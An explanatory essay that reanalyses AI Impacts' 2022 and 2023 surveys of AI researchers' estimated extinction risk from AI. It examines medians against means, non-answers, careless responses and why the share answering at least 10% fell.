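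### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance

In 2023, a claim circulated widely that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from the 2022 survey's loss-of-control question, which 162 people answered, with a median of 10%. At least half of them therefore answered 10% or more, so the claim is correct for those 162 people.

In an online discussion of the 2022 results, a reader who had analysed the data objected that "at least 10%" should be "10%". The reader also thought it unfair to cite the survey's 738 responses beside results from two extinction questions, one answered by 149 people and the other by 162. Another participant accepted the point about the numbers but replied that "at least" was clearly correct in the statement that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The reply was right about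 the 48%, which counts everyone who answered 10% or more. The median answer to the loss-of-control question, however, was a single figure, 10%.

The first reader also reported that 62 of the 162 people (38%) answered 20% or more. For the median to be 10%, about 82 people must have answered 10% or more, so at least about 20 gave answers of 10% or more but below 20%. Most of them probably wrote exactly 10. If nearly all did, the same answers could be described as "half see at least a 10% chance" or "about four in ten see more than a 10% chance".

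Only 162 people answered because AI Impacts sends most questions to a random fraction of respondents, not because everyone else refused. But with so few answers, a share near one half has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 43% or 57%.

In the 2023 survey, about 47% of the 2,637 respondents across the three single-probability versions answered 10% or more, so "nearly half" held up in a sample sixteen times as large. The original claim was still selective, because it used the question with the highest answers and left out that the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

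Treating the median as the point that exactly half of respondents reached can also understate the share who gave that probability or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the 2023 respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. When many respondents give exactly the median answer, half is only the minimum. On the five-outcome question, which also had a median of 5%, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more.

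### Why the mean is so far above the median

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% as AI researchers' mean estimate of the extinction risk within 100 years. IFLScience reports a "mean prediction" of 5% for the same question, but 5% is the median. Readers could easily conclude that the two figures come from different surveys.

The gap arises because most answers are low and a minority are very high. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found the same pattern in ESPAI's 2023 timing questions. The table shows respondents' estimates of the chance that machines will be able to do every human occupation within a given number of years. The last column is the 85th percentile.

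| Within | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 20 years | 2% | 12.3% | 30% |
| 50 years | 10% | 24.7% | 60% |

The gap between the mean and the median is smaller for an event that people consider about as likely as not. On a similar question about machines doing every task within 40 years, the median was 50% and the mean was 54.6%.

### Removing answers of 50% from the mean

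Suppose *n* people answer a question and their mean is *m*, so their answers add up to *nm*. If a share *d* of them wrote 50 to mean "I don't know", removing those answers subtracts 50*dn* from the total and leaves *n*(1 − *d*) people. The new mean is

(*m* − 50*d*) / (1 − *d*).

If the mean is 16% and 5% of respondents are removed, the formula gives (16 − 2.5) / 0.95 ≈ 14.2%. The next table shows the results for the means that Grace and colleagues report for 2023.

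| Question | Reported mean | After removing 2% of respondents | After removing 5% | After removing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 16.2% | 15.5% | 14.4% | 12.4% |
| Loss-of-control version | 19.4% | 18.8% | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| Hundred-year version | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% | 10.4% |

Even if one respondent in ten wrote 50 without meaning it as an estimate, the mean for the general version would still be more than twice the median.

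The formula also helps with the earlier puzzle of why largely the same people averaged 16.2% on the general version but only 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes. Suppose everyone with no idea wrote 50 on the first question and 20 on the second. Removing them lowers both means, and the means become equal when 16.2 − 50*d* = 9 − 20*d*, so *d* is 24%. Nearly everyone in the top quarter of answers to the general version, which apparently began at 20%, would have to have had no idea. Non-answers may explain some of the gap but can't plausibly explain all of it.

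### What low answers contribute to the mean

The low answers, which the percent format seems most likely to inflate, have little effect on the mean. On the general version, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. About a quarter of all respondents apparently answered 1% or less, and another quarter between 1% and 5%. Together, the answers below 10% add at most 1.8 points to the mean, so if everyone who gave them really believed the chance was zero, the mean would fall only from 16.2% to about 14.4%.

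An odds format could thus reduce the median to one in millions while the mean stayed above 14%, if the more worried respondents kept their answers. How a survey handles tiny probabilities therefore matters less for estimating the average probability researchers assign than for estimating what a typical researcher believes.

Some analysts see this as a defect of the mean. Adamczewski compares it with the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of those odds and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls to 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds to 1.0%.

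The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to differences between small probabilities, which people may not be able to distinguish, and a single answer of 0 reduces it to 0. Adamczewski therefore tried raising all probabilities below a lower limit to that limit, and reducing all those above an upper limit to that limit. On the timing questions, the geometric mean of odds came close to the ordinary mean when the limits were about 10% and 90%. So most differences between probabilities below 10% barely affect the ordinary mean. Adamczewski chose the median for the main results, but with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

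### Non-answers in the "at least 10%" group

People who write 50 to mean "I don't know" and people who split the five outcomes evenly both count towards the share of respondents giving at least 10%. If these people make up a fraction *d* of all respondents, removing them changes that share from *t* to (*t* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

On the general version, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 47% to 44% if an analyst removed 5% of respondents, and to 41% if the analyst removed 10%. On the five-outcome question, the share would fall from 38% to about 35% if the analyst removed 5% of respondents as even splitters, and to about 31% if the analyst removed 10%.

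Even splits affect the tail share much more than the mean. An answer of 20% is only 11 points above the five-outcome mean of 9%, so if 10% of all respondents gave that answer, removing them would lower the mean only to 7.8%. But an answer of 20% adds as much to the tail share as an answer of 90% when the threshold is 20% or lower. A threshold above 20% would exclude the even splits, and about one in ten respondents still gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 25% chance.

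These corrections would not change the conclusion that a large minority answered 10% or more. The five-outcome share would drop below a quarter only if about 17% of all respondents were even splitters, which is nearly half of those who answered 10% or more.

### Careless and joking answers

Some people type a number without reading the question, misunderstand it or answer as a joke. ESPAI's timing questions give a rough idea of how often this happens, because each requires three linked pairs of years and probabilities. The probability that a milestone has happened can't fall as more time passes, but Grace and colleagues found that 206 of 2,752 participants gave at least one set of answers in which it did. The team excluded 555 such sets, about 3% of the total. Some of these people had probably misunderstood the task, since 67 participants gave probabilities that added up to 100.

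The single-probability questions have no similar check, so a 100 typed as a joke looks the same as a 100 from someone certain of doom. The cleaning rules could also move a few sincere people across a threshold. Grace and colleagues changed answers such as "<20" to 20, and under the same rule a researcher who wrote "<10" would count as giving at least 10%.

A few careless answers hardly change a large share but can greatly inflate a small one. Suppose 3% of respondents type 100 as a joke. If 45% of the others answer 10% or higher, the reported share is 47%. If 1% of the others answer 90% or higher, the reported share is 4%, four times the share among the others.

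This is a reason to be cautious about the 3% of respondents in 2016 who put at least 50% on extremely bad outcomes. Careless answers could account for much of that figure, but they are a poor explanation for the rise to 9% in 2022 unless researchers had become far more careless.

Jokes also affect the mean more than non-answers do. On the general version, each 1% of respondents who type 100 as a joke raises the mean by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 points for each 1% who type 50 as a non-answer. Some respondents must have answered above 50%, because the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 23 points, and it could have been at most about 22 if everyone in the top quarter had written exactly 50. The published summaries don't show how many of the higher answers were sincere.

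Careless answers can also understate concern. Respondents who wanted to finish quickly and collect their $50 may have typed 0 or 1, which would lower both the mean and the share of worried researchers. Comparing a person's two answers, which could identify doubtful 50s, could also help catch these. Someone who gave "extremely bad" outcomes 0% and then put the chance of extinction at 100% was probably not serious about at least one answer.

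Low effort is a broader concern than carelessness. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey and told Scientific American that most respondents probably don't carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Dietterich is very likely right, since the survey takes about 15 minutes. But even a hasty 10%, unlike a joking 100%, reflects the respondent's impression that the risk is not negligible.

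### The fall from 48% to 38%

The share of respondents who put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023. That is more than four times the standard error, so chance is not a good explanation. But because many respondents answer exactly 10%, a large change in the share need not mean a large change in opinion.

If one respondent in ten had moved from 10% to 5%, the tail share would have fallen by the full ten points, but the mean would have fallen by only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. The mean actually fell by about five points, from 14% to 9%. Small moves like these could therefore explain the drop in the tail share but only about a tenth of the drop in the mean.

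Much of the rest must have come from higher answers. In AI Impacts' 2022 data, the 9% of respondents who answered 50% or more contributed at least 4.5 points to the mean. In 2023, only about one in ten answered 25% or more.

It is less clear that researchers had become less worried. The mean for the general version rose from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023, while the mean for the loss-of-control version fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. The 2022 groups were too small to reliably detect a change of a point or two. But a true five-point fall in the general version's mean would rarely have appeared as a slight rise by chance.

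The fall may also have occurred because people quit the survey. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents answered the five-outcome question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If all 179 missing respondents would have answered below 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36% instead of 48%, and there would have been no fall. That is an extreme assumption, and the single-probability questions are evidence against it. More than a quarter of respondents quit before the end in 2022, so if unworried people had been much more likely to quit, the 2022 answers to those questions should also have been too high, and their means should have dropped in 2023.

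The cause may therefore be something that affected only the five-outcome question. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of some questions between the two rounds, and answers about unfamiliar risks can depend on what people have just read. If that is what happened, the fall from 48% to 38% was due more to the questionnaire than to AI researchers changing their minds.
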